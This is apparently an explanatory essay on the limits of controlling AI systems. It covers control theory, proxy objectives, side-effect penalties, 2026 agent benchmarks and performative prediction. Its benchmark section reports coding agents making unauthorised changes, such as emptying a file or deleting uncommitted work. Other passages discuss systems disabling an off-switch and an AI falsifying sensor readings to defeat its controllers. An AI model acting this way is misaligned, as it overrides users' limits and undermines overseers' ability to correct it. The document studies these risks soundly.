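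Better measurements no longer help once the factor is uncertain enough. Suppose the factor could be anything from 3 to 5, and the controller measures *x* as exactly 10. It subtracts the expected 40, but the value before correction could be anywhere from 30 to 50, so an error of up to 10 remains, as large as the original one. Okano and Ishii show that no data rate is enough in their setting once the uncertainty in the factor reaches 1 in either direction. Their controller does not estimate the factor from its errors, and one that did could do better if the factor stayed the same. Feedback greatly reduces the need for an accurate world model, as the heated room shows, but it does not remove that need when errors grow quickly.

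### When corrections arrive late

If the same variable goes three steps without correction, any error grows by a factor of 4³ = 64, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.64. If new disturbances of up to 1 also arrive at each step, they can add up to another 1 + 4 + 16 = 21.

Kostina and colleagues extend their result to fixed delays, so a delay need not make control impossible. But the delay lets the variable stray much further before the correction takes effect. If people can tolerate an error of 10, a controller that allows an error of 21 is inadequate even though it always brings the variable back eventually.

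The damage from a delay depends on how much the error grows in the meantime. An error that grows by 2% a year is only about 2.4 times as large after 44 years, while one that quadruples every minute is about a million times as large after ten minutes. Chemists took about 44 years to recognise the threat from chlorofluorocarbon coolants, but the damage was slow enough for governments to agree in 1987 to limit these gases. Chin and colleagues give the political example of a democracy whose elections are too far apart for voters to correct its mistakes in time.

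Delay can make sensible corrections harmful. Suppose a room keeps its temperature unless someone heats or cools it, and a controller always corrects for the full measured error but uses a reading two steps old. If the room has been one degree too warm for three readings, the errors run 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the swings keep getting larger. The controller goes on cooling after the room has reached the target because it is responding to old readings. If it corrects for only a quarter of the measured error each time, the room settles down, but the controller responds more slowly to a real change in the weather.

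### Disturbances larger than the design allows

Robust control guarantees that a system will stay within a safe range for every disturbance up to a stated size, so nobody has to forecast which one will occur. Many robust designs, including Okano and Ishii's, also allow for stated errors in the world model.

Kostina and colleagues describe a simple case. Let the error grow by a factor *a* between 1 and 2 at each step, and let disturbances never exceed *B*. A controller that learns only whether *x* is positive or negative can keep it within

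*B* / (1 − *a*/2)

of the target. With *a* = 1.5 and *B* = 1, the limit is 4. The controller pushes *x* by 3 units towards zero at every step. If *x* is between 0 and 4, growth takes it to between 0 and 6, the push brings it to between −3 and 3, and the disturbance can move it no further than −4 or 4. The same holds on the negative side. The guarantee lasts forever, even if an opponent chooses the worst possible disturbance each time.

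Now suppose that a single disturbance of 4 occurs when *x* is already at 4. Growth takes *x* to 6, the controller's push brings it down to 3, and the disturbance raises it to 7. Above 6, the error grows by more than the push can remove, so *x* keeps rising even without further disturbances. It reaches 1.5 × 7 − 3 = 7.5 at the next step, then 8.25, and about 64 after ten steps. The guarantee covered only sequences of small disturbances, so it can fail after a single large one.

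Other systems fail more gently. Suppose a heater at full power can keep a room 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. It can hold the room at 20 degrees as long as the outdoor temperature stays at or above −10. At −15 outdoors, the room cools to 15 degrees, and it recovers when the weather improves. How dangerous it is to exceed the design limit depends on whether the system tends to settle or to keep moving further from its target when control is too weak.

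Kostina and colleagues' remedy for the runaway case is a controller that regularly checks whether *x* has left the expected range. If it has, the controller stops correcting, searches larger and larger intervals until it finds *x*, and then resumes with bigger corrections. This emergency mode keeps the error finite on average even when disturbances have no maximum size, provided that very large ones are rare enough. But the proof assumes no limit on the size of a correction. If the largest possible correction is 3 units, finding *x* at 7 does not help, so an emergency plan needs spare capacity for correction as well as good information.

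### Whether a controller needs a world model

If feedback needed no world model, it would not matter much that every world model is incomplete. But the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The claim is still influential, and Chin and colleagues cite it when they argue that a decision-maker needs a model that captures all the features necessary for control.

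Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean a regulator that behaves like a simplified copy of the system it regulates. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish the claim in its paper's title, because it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. For example, when two responses to a situation work equally well, a regulator could choose between them at random. It would regulate just as well as a simpler one, but its behaviour would no longer copy the system's. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that critics have also found the definitions of "model" and "good" too loose.

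Control engineers have a more precise result called the internal model principle. Ruffini explains that, for linear systems, a controller can cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a working copy of the process that generates them. This "model" can be very simple. The earlier heater left the room at 19 degrees because it responded only to the present shortfall. A heater that also adds up past shortfalls keeps raising its output until the room reaches 20. The running total counts as a model of a constant disturbance, even though it includes nothing about weather or walls. The principle also concerns perfect regulation, and for most purposes 19 degrees is good enough.

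Virgo and colleagues redefine "model" and prove a theorem that covers all good regulators. They call a regulator good if, from at least one starting condition, it and its environment stay within a desired set of states forever. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive, and they always imply that the goal is being met. The observer supplies this interpretation, and more than one may fit the same regulator.

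The theorem applies even to a doorstop, because an observer can attribute to it one unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be and will stay there. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one, by contrast, would have beliefs that track the case. Because a model in this sense can be trivial, Virgo and colleagues reject the advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their own theorem, to design every regulator by building a model first.

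Ruffini uses "model" to mean shared information: a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing its program shortens the shortest possible description of the world. Regulation counts as good if it makes the record of results simpler, as when a room held at a steady 20 degrees produces temperatures that take fewer bits to describe than those of an unheated room. If switching the regulator on shortens the description of the results by Δ bits, the probability that the information it shares with the world falls short of Δ by at least *k* bits is at most a constant times 2^(−*k*). For *k* = 20, that limit is about a millionth of the constant.

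This result is probabilistic and depends heavily on the assumption that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones. A thermostat with a very short program can turn a year of irregular temperatures into a nearly constant record, which may save thousands of bits, yet it cannot share more information with the world than its program contains. This ordinary situation is extremely improbable under the theorem because the theorem assumes that complicated weather is improbable. Ruffini's weaker claim is easier to accept, since even a simple thermostat reflects a few facts about its world, such as that heating raises the temperature.

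*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion about more capable systems. A "model" here is a set of approximate probabilities for what each action leads to in each state, and an observer can work these out from the actions the agent chooses for different goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with an unknown probability. An experimenter gives the robot a choice between two goals: that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent robot pursues the likelier goal. The experimenter can estimate the probability by replacing 30 with other numbers and seeing where the robot's choice switches.

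For an agent that can handle sequences of up to *n* sub-goals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a probability *P* recovered this way is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most about 0.075. Richens and colleagues also prove that no useful model of this kind can be recovered from an agent that only pursues immediate results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

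The same formula shows why even a very competent agent can miss dangerous effects. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent could achieve its goals reliably without having learned that the outcome ever happens. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible disasters. It therefore gives good reason to expect general AI systems to contain world models, but not to expect those models to include rare or permanent harms.

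None of these results requires a controller to have a complete model of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about the world models engineers build for AI agents, which need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose. An incomplete model becomes a problem when it leaves out a variable that the controller must hold steady, or something that can push that variable out of range.

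### What the limits imply for AI systems

The theorems limit control of the variables that someone has to keep within bounds, which need not include everything an AI system affects. The data-rate theorem adds up only the errors that grow, and Ashby's law allows one response to serve many disturbances when the results are acceptable. For example, a city that wants quiet mornings on Mill Street does not have to track the route of every car in the region.

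The theorems also do not establish how many variables human safety depends on. People need air, food, water and a tolerable temperature, but each of these depends on many other variables, and nobody has a full list. Anyone who uses these limits to argue that AGI cannot be controlled, as Ellen does, has to supply that list, the speed at which errors grow and the strength of the available corrections. Anyone who claims that feedback will be enough needs the same information. Without it, the theorems cannot settle whether enough control is possible.

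A large number of variables would not by itself make control impossible. If a million independent errors each doubled every second, controlling them would require a little over a million bits per second under the data-rate theorem, which a home internet connection can carry. It would be harder to build a million suitable sensors, learn how each error grows and find a separate correction for each one. AI systems could help with all three and respond much faster than people, but they might equally create new disturbances faster than anyone could add sensors and corrections.

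An AI system that worked against its controllers would cause a different problem, because the theorems assume that the controller's measurements have not been falsified. In the robust-control example, the controller can withstand any sequence of disturbances up to size 1. But if *x* is at 4 and a tampered sensor sends one false bit, reporting that *x* is negative, the controller pushes 3 units the wrong way. Even without a disturbance, *x* jumps to 9, which is past the point of recovery.

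Even accurate sensors do not help people correct an effect when its first measurable sign is a catastrophe. Wiener warned about this situation, in which nobody can intervene in time.

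## Effects that the objective leaves out

Many effects that people fail to predict are harmless and don't need to be corrected. Extra cars on Mill Street warm the asphalt slightly, which bothers nobody, but they also make noise that bothers the residents. An unmodelled effect is harmful when it reduces something people value without bringing a benefit worth the loss.

Noise could be missing from the route app's world model, from its objective, or from both. The objective is a proxy objective, a measurable goal, such as short travel times, that stands in for everything people care about. If noise were missing only from the world model, the app would cause it by accident. If noise were missing only from the objective, the app would predict it correctly and cause it anyway whenever that saved a second. Better prediction does not solve this second problem and may even make it worse by revealing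 more ways to save time by causing noise.

### What happens to the attributes left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with *L* attributes that people value, where more of each is always better. The proxy objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI system keeps changing the world to maximize the proxy objective.

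Their first theorem is that if this process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. The proxy objective would rise, so the state could not have been final. This can happen even if the system is not hostile to the missing attributes, as long as it has a use for the resources that sustain them.

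The theorem does not show that people end up worse off, as a small example makes clear. Let *a* be the time drivers save and *b* be how quiet the streets are, where neither is negative and *a* + *b* ≤ 10. The true value is ln(1 + *a*) + ln(1 + *b*), so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy objective is *a* alone.

| Time saved (*a*) | Quiet (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
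| 1 | 5 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.58 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.40 |

At first the system uses spare resources, and everyone gains. After (5, 5) it can save more time only by reducing quiet, and the true value falls. The true value drops below its starting level only when *a* passes about 9.9, so the city would be better off than before if it stopped the system at almost any point.

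The loss in this example is small because quiet cannot fall below zero. If *b* could approach −1, the true value would fall without limit, and at *b* = −0.999 it would already be about −4.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition for such unlimited loss. For every value *u*, the set of physically possible states worth at least *u* must be compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall forever within it. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. If this holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value down to *u* or below, however low *u* is.

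This condition can result from diminishing returns, but it does not always hold. If the true value were *a* + *b*, people would accept any amount of noise for an equal amount of time saved. The final state (10, 0) would be worth 10, compared with 6 at the start, and optimising *a* would do no damage. So the theorem depends on people needing some of everything, which is plausible for food and air but less so for many smaller comforts.

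### When the objective includes every attribute

The obvious fix is to add quiet to the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this is enough. It responds partly to *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), which argues that the earlier model considers too few kinds of proxy, because an objective can include everything people value and still be too simple.

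Suppose that the city gives the system the objective 1.01*a* + *b*, which includes both attributes and weights them almost equally. The system still ends at (10, 0), where the objective is 10.1, instead of at (5, 5), where it is 10.05. It gives up all the quiet to raise the objective by half a percent, because the objective omits the diminishing returns. Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds in which the attributes have upper and lower limits. If people put a low value on a state where no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective that increases with every attribute would lead a sufficiently powerful system to that state. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

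In another of their models, training guarantees that the AI system values most states of the world exactly as people do. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. The AI system gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash 1. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe makes each state's probability proportional to its initial probability times *e*^(*kg*), where *g* is the system's rating and *k* its optimising power. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the chance of a crash rises from 25% at *k* = 0 to about 70% at *k* = 10 and 99% at *k* = 50.

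With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and an error about one of them could still be fatal. This result assumes that people rate every setting below a perfect 1, so a mistaken rating of 1 beats all the others. If people rate some settings at 1, disaster is generally certain only when the AI system is wrong about all of those settings as well as the crash. In a third model, where states vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic objective always exists, however rare and small the permitted disagreements are. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the true value function at the worst possible state, and a powerful enough optimiser finds the spike.

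These theorems show that catastrophic objectives can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike as unnatural. The tests in these two models are also weak because they limit only how often the system is badly wrong, not how wrong it can be. If its ratings were within 0.05 of the true value in every state, maximising them would lose at most 0.1. Few developers could guarantee this, because it would have to hold in states nobody has seen, but it means that the danger comes from a large error that the system can find and reach, not from small errors in themselves.

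### How realistic the assumptions are

Both papers derive their worst results from unlimited optimisation, but real AI systems stop well short of that. Developers often end training early or keep a system close to an earlier version of itself, which has a similar effect to stopping the traffic system at *a* = 7. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even an objective containing very little information about what people want can do some good if its designer limits optimisation by the right amount. However, the theorem does not specify that amount. In the traffic example, the city would have to measure quiet to find it, and if the city could measure quiet, it could have included quiet in the objective.

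Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much information a safe objective would need if a very capable system pursued it without limits. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and assume that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The objective must then carry at least

(1/*p*) × *D*

bits of information about what people want. Here *p* is the greatest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures how much better a safe result is than the result of optimising an arbitrary objective. The factor 1/*p* appears because many safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to identify alternatives.

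The paper suggests that the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but the total depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose that *p* is one in a billion, that a safe result scores 0.5, and that optimising an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, including the theorem's allowance for variation. *D* is then about 2.3 bits and the total is about 290 megabytes, much less than the text used to train a modern AI system. The total would reach the paper's figure only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare among all possible outcomes. That may be true if "all possible outcomes" means every arrangement of matter, but the claim needs an argument. The paper does extend the theorem to cases where similar outcomes have equal value, and expects the requirement to remain very large.

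Competition for resources is the assumption that varies most from case to case. If quiet did not compete with travel time, the system could reach (10, 5), which is worth 4.19. A city might come close with better traffic lights or quieter road surfaces. Growth can also hide a loss. If new technology raised the resource limit from 10 to 20, the extreme state (20, 0) would be worth 3.04, more than the city had at the start, despite having no quiet. This would not happen with something people cannot live without, because no amount of growth would make up for losing it.

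The objective is also fixed in the main theorems. People often revise the objectives of real systems, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when people can revise the objective.

### Changing the objective as harm appears

In this version of the model, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and can give the AI system a new objective or switch it off. The person calculates each attribute's sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of resources spent on increasing it slightly, and puts the most sensitive attributes in the objective.

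Suppose the traffic system can pursue only one attribute at a time. At (1, 5) the sensitivities are 1/2 for time and 1/6 for quiet, so the city asks for time. At (5, 5) both are 1/6, and the city switches the system off because this is the best possible state. If the city did not inspect the system again until (7, 3), the sensitivity for quiet would be twice that for time, and the city would ask for quiet until the two were equal again.

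Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of updating keeps improving the world until the most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. The proof assumes that the system changes the world slowly enough between inspections and does not waste resources. If the system can waste resources, it could destroy a lot of quiet to save one second, and the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is switching it off immediately.

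The person in the model also sees every attribute and knows what each is worth, which is a large assumption when nobody has modelled the effects in question. The model also applies only if the damage is reversible. A city can make a street quiet again by changing the objective, but that will not bring back a medieval bridge that collapsed under the traffic.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to hold every missing attribute constant while the system works. Any gain in the proxy objective is then a real gain. Starting from (1, 2), for example, the system could raise *a* to 8 with *b* still at 2, which increases the true value from 1.79 to 3.30. They admit it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Several researchers have tried to do this with a general penalty for side effects.

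### Penalties for changing the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward an AI system earns for its task. The penalty depends on which states of the world the system can no longer reach, or can reach only with more difficulty. Let *R*(*s*; *x*) measure how easily it can get from state *s* to state *x*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. If *s* is the present state and *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, the penalty is a constant *β* times

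(1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where |*S*| is the number of possible states. Take a room with five vases, each intact or broken, which gives 32 states. Count only whether a state can be reached at all, and let the baseline be the room with every vase intact. Breaking one vase puts 16 of the 32 states permanently out of reach, so the sum is 0.5. Breaking all five puts 31 out of reach, for a sum of 0.97. A simpler penalty, based on whether the system can still return to the baseline, would be 1 in both cases, so after the first vase the system would have no reason to spare the others.

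Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compares what the system could achieve instead of where it could go. The designer adds some auxiliary goals, which may be random. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the best long-run score the system could get on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The system then maximises

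*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is now the reward for the task and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the system could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would reduce these scores to 4 and 9. The total change is 7 out of 20, so with *λ* = 0.67 the system loses about 0.23 of reward. The hope is that an action which spoils many arbitrary goals would probably also spoil the unknown goals that people care about.

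Both methods need a baseline, and a bad one causes strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, systems using either method took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible. In another, the system earns a reward for rescuing a vase before it falls off the end of a belt and breaks. When the baseline was the world as it would have been had the system never acted, many versions collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, since it would have broken without them.

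Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but doing nothing can itself cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. A system driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

The designer also has to decide which changes to penalise. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because a system that disables its off-switch gains the ability to pursue nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Attainable utility preservation passed all five of their gridworld tests, an earlier version of relative reachability passed three, and a system with no penalty passed two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the same baseline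 as attainable utility preservation and also penalised gains.

These successes relied on perfect simulators. A version of attainable utility preservation that lacked a simulator failed the off-switch test, because disabling the switch made little difference until a later step. A side-effect penalty can therefore count a delayed effect only if the world model predicts it. With such a penalty, designers don't have to list every bad effect in advance, but the system must still represent the effect in some way. If the route app has no noise data and none of its auxiliary goals depends on noise, it can make a quiet street noisy without being penalized.

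*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests a side-effect penalty based on a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The tests used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. Across four tasks, side effects fell to between 28% and about 75% of what an unpenalised system caused. The penalised system earned more reward on two tasks, about the same on one, and less on another. A cruder penalty for any changed cell often prevented more side effects when the surroundings were static, but it usually left the system unable to earn any reward in the task where new cells kept appearing. When the auxiliary-goal penalty was too strong, the system stopped moving.

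*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method for choosing *λ*, the strength of the penalty, by adjusting it while the system operates. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is useful for mistakes that people can notice and survive but much less reassuring if a single mistake could be fatal.

### Side effects of AI agents in 2026

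AI agents now work with email, company records and computer files, where researchers can count their side effects directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 AI systems on 201 office tasks. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some agents also commented on an internal ticket. The agents made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the user's goal.

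Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. Agents made unauthorised changes about twice as often when records were linked as when they were isolated. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks, but their rates of unauthorised changes were 7.5% and 23.9%. This suggests that agents can avoid side effects without completing fewer tasks.

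*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for coding agents. Newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed about 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm the researchers were testing for. One task was to append one file to another with a script that could run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent managed this by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. However, Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by altering tasks until weaker agents caused the harm, and kept the 150 best examples. The results show that stronger agents still make these mistakes, but the 37% is weak evidence of how often they make them in ordinary work.

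*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) similarly found that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and left behind unrequested test files or draft scripts in up to 79% of system tasks. A stray script is usually only a nuisance. These benchmarks mostly record whether an agent went beyond its instructions, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* explicitly does not measure how much harm resulted.

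*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) provides better evidence about harm, from an analysis of 20,574 real sessions. When an agent departed from what its user wanted, it usually caused no lasting damage. Of the 1,372 cases that did cause damage, about 76% affected only the code or the task in progress, and users could usually repair the damage. Only 11 cases were in the most severe category, and most of those affected the wider project or something outside it. One agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. The analysis covers only what was visible during the sessions, so it would miss damage that users discovered afterwards.

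The benchmarks use a list of changes that the user authorised as their baseline, which is simpler than the baselines used in the gridworld penalties. This works for an email account, where a program can record every change. It would not detect that a colleague missed a train because the agent moved a meeting, even though the agent had permission to move it.

### Whether random effects cancel out

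One argument that unmodelled effects do little damage overall is that nobody chose them for their harmfulness, so some should be good and others bad. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total is typically only about 100 units in either direction, or 1% of what it would be if all the effects were good or all were bad.

The opposing view is that human life needs a narrow range of conditions, and that there are far more ways to leave that range than to improve on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a mathematical version of this view, the compactness condition in their theorem, but do not test it against the real world.

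In the traffic example, small random effects nearly cancel out, while large ones tend to do harm. Suppose that at (1, 5) a random effect is equally likely to raise or lower quiet by 1 unit. Because of diminishing returns, the loss from less quiet is slightly larger than the gain from more, and the average net loss is about 0.014. If the effect is 3 units in either direction, the average net loss is about 0.14, ten times as much.

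Random changes can also accumulate. If people can tolerate a condition only within 10 units of its present level, and it moves up or down by 1 unit at random each month, it will leave the tolerable range after 100 months on average, even though its average change is zero. If leaving the range is fatal, later changes in the opposite direction cannot help. But this calculation assumes that nothing pushes the condition back. Bodies, ecosystems and governments all correct some disturbances, and even a fairly weak correction can keep such a condition in range for much longer.

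Marklund and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by distinguishing random actions from random outcomes. Random actions are mostly harmless because it takes competence to change the world much. A humanoid robot that moved its joints at random would fall over and lie there. Random outcomes on a large scale, however, would probably be terrible. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursued a randomly chosen goal might make the world unlivable for people. The side effects of a capable AI system fall somewhere between the two, because the system does not choose them but they accompany effective, large-scale action.

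Side effects are often not random, so they can add up instead of cancelling out. In the traffic example, once resources run short, any further time saved means less quiet. Many copies of one AI system may also make the same mistake at once. The argument that side effects cancel out is therefore weakest where AI systems compete with people for land, energy or attention, and strongest for small, unrelated effects that people can repair.

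Over the past two centuries, people have transformed the land, the air and the chemicals around them, while average life expectancy worldwide has risen from about 30 years to more than 70. This is some evidence that large changes are not usually harmful. But people adopted many of those changes because they were useful, and they reversed some of the harmful ones, such as leaded petrol. It is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if systems whose objectives left out human health made changes on that scale.

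## Effects that come back as new inputs

An AI system's outputs can change the people who use it and the data it later learns from. For example, a route app's estimate of the travel time on Mill Street may be right until a thousand drivers follow its advice to go that way. More records from before the app's release would not prevent this error, because the advice itself causes it. If the developers retrain the app on the new records, it may start sending drivers elsewhere, which would empty Mill Street and make the new estimate wrong too.

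### Retraining on data the system has changed

A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as examples. The app's forecast of a quick drive is self-negating. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a bank's forecast can be self-fulfilling if the bank charges higher interest to customers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

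In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced a theory of what happens when developers keep retraining a system on data it has influenced. Let *θ* be the system's settings and *D*(*θ*) the data that people produce while those settings are in use. People's response has sensitivity *ε* if, for any two settings,

*W*(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ *ε* |*θ* − *θ*′|,

where *W* is the average distance the data would have to move to turn one set into the other. So when the settings change by one unit, the data shift by at most *ε* units.

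Suppose an AI system at a news site predicts how many thousand people will read the next crime story, and the site gives a story more prominence when the prediction is higher. Ten thousand people would read it anyway, and each predicted thousand adds *ε* thousand more. If the developers always reset the prediction to the latest count, then

*θ*(*t*+1) = 10 + *εθ*(*t*).

| Retrainings | Prediction if *ε* = 0.5 | Prediction if *ε* = 1.2 |
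|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With *ε* = 0.5, the prediction settles at 20, which is stable in the theory's terms because retraining gives the same prediction. With *ε* = 1.2, the prediction grows without limit in the equation, but on a real site it would stop growing when there were no more readers to gain.

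A self-negating prediction may not settle if people respond to it strongly enough. For example, a detour might save 10 minutes when an app predicts no saving, with each predicted minute attracting enough drivers to cut the actual saving by 1.2 minutes. If the app always predicts the last saving it measured, the savings run 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9 minutes. The swings keep growing because each predicted minute removes more than one actual minute.

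The general condition also depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, summarise the result. Let *γ* be the loss's strong convexity, which measures how sharply it curves around its minimum. Let *β* be its smoothness, which limits how much a one-unit shift in the data can change its slope. Repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

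*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance from that point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which is less than 1. In the news example, with half the squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are both 1, so *ε* has to be below 1.

No finite *ε* describes a response that jumps. Suppose the app sends everyone down Mill Street when it puts the chance of a jam at 50% or less, and otherwise sends nobody. A forecast of 0 causes a jam, so the developers retrain the app to forecast 1. The app then sends nobody, the street stays clear, and the next forecast is 0 again. Such thresholds are common. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at the cut-off that decides who gets extra help.

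### Stable results can be bad ones

The news site's prediction of 20,000 readers is perfectly accurate, but only because the site acted on it. The site cannot tell from this accuracy whether its readers wanted twice as much attention to crime. Similarly, a bank could make perfect predictions by charging so much interest that nobody could repay their loans and forecasting that everyone would default.

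A stable setting can even be the worst one by the system's own loss, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove. In a simple version of their example, people respond to a setting *θ* with *z* = 0.75*θ*, and the loss is

(*z* − *θ*)²/2 − *z*²/2.

This loss penalises inaccuracy and rewards values of *z* far from zero. Retraining treats *z* as given, so it keeps moving *θ* towards *z* and ends at zero, where the loss is 0. But once people have responded, the loss at any *θ* is −*θ*²/4, which is highest at zero. At *θ* = 10, it would be −25. Miller and colleagues compare stable systems to echo chambers, where people hear their own ideas repeated and learn little about whether those ideas make sense outside.

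Finding the best setting is harder than recognising a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a setting is stable using data from that setting alone, but must know how people would respond to every other setting to confirm that it is the best. For a navigation app or a chatbot, that requires either a good model of its users or many experiments on them.

### People and AI systems amplifying each other's biases

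Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested how a small human bias changes as it passes through an AI system and back to people. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their 5,000 judgements chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

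Another 50 people then did the task with this system, which showed its answer after they gave their own on each trial. They chose "more sad" about 50% of the time before they saw any AI answers, and 61% of the time by the last of six blocks of trials. When people took the AI system's place in the chain, the final group's judgements did not change significantly. Participants who believed the AI's answers came from a person also learned the bias, but less strongly, reaching 55%.

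The AI system amplified the bias because the judgements it learned from were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot retrained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. They then trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it chose "more sad" every time. When the faces give no information about the label, always choosing the more common one gives the most accurate predictions.

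In another experiment, people saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They then picked a white man as the most likely manager in 38% of choices, up from 32%. In a separate task about moving dots, an AI system that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised people's average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate system reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so this kind of influence can also improve judgement.

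These experiments are good evidence that people learn an AI system's bias, but weaker evidence of a runaway loop, because the experimenters never retrained the system on the second group's judgements. People may also correct their own bias. In the first group, who worked without AI, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% afterwards. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the AI-induced bias lasts.

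### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

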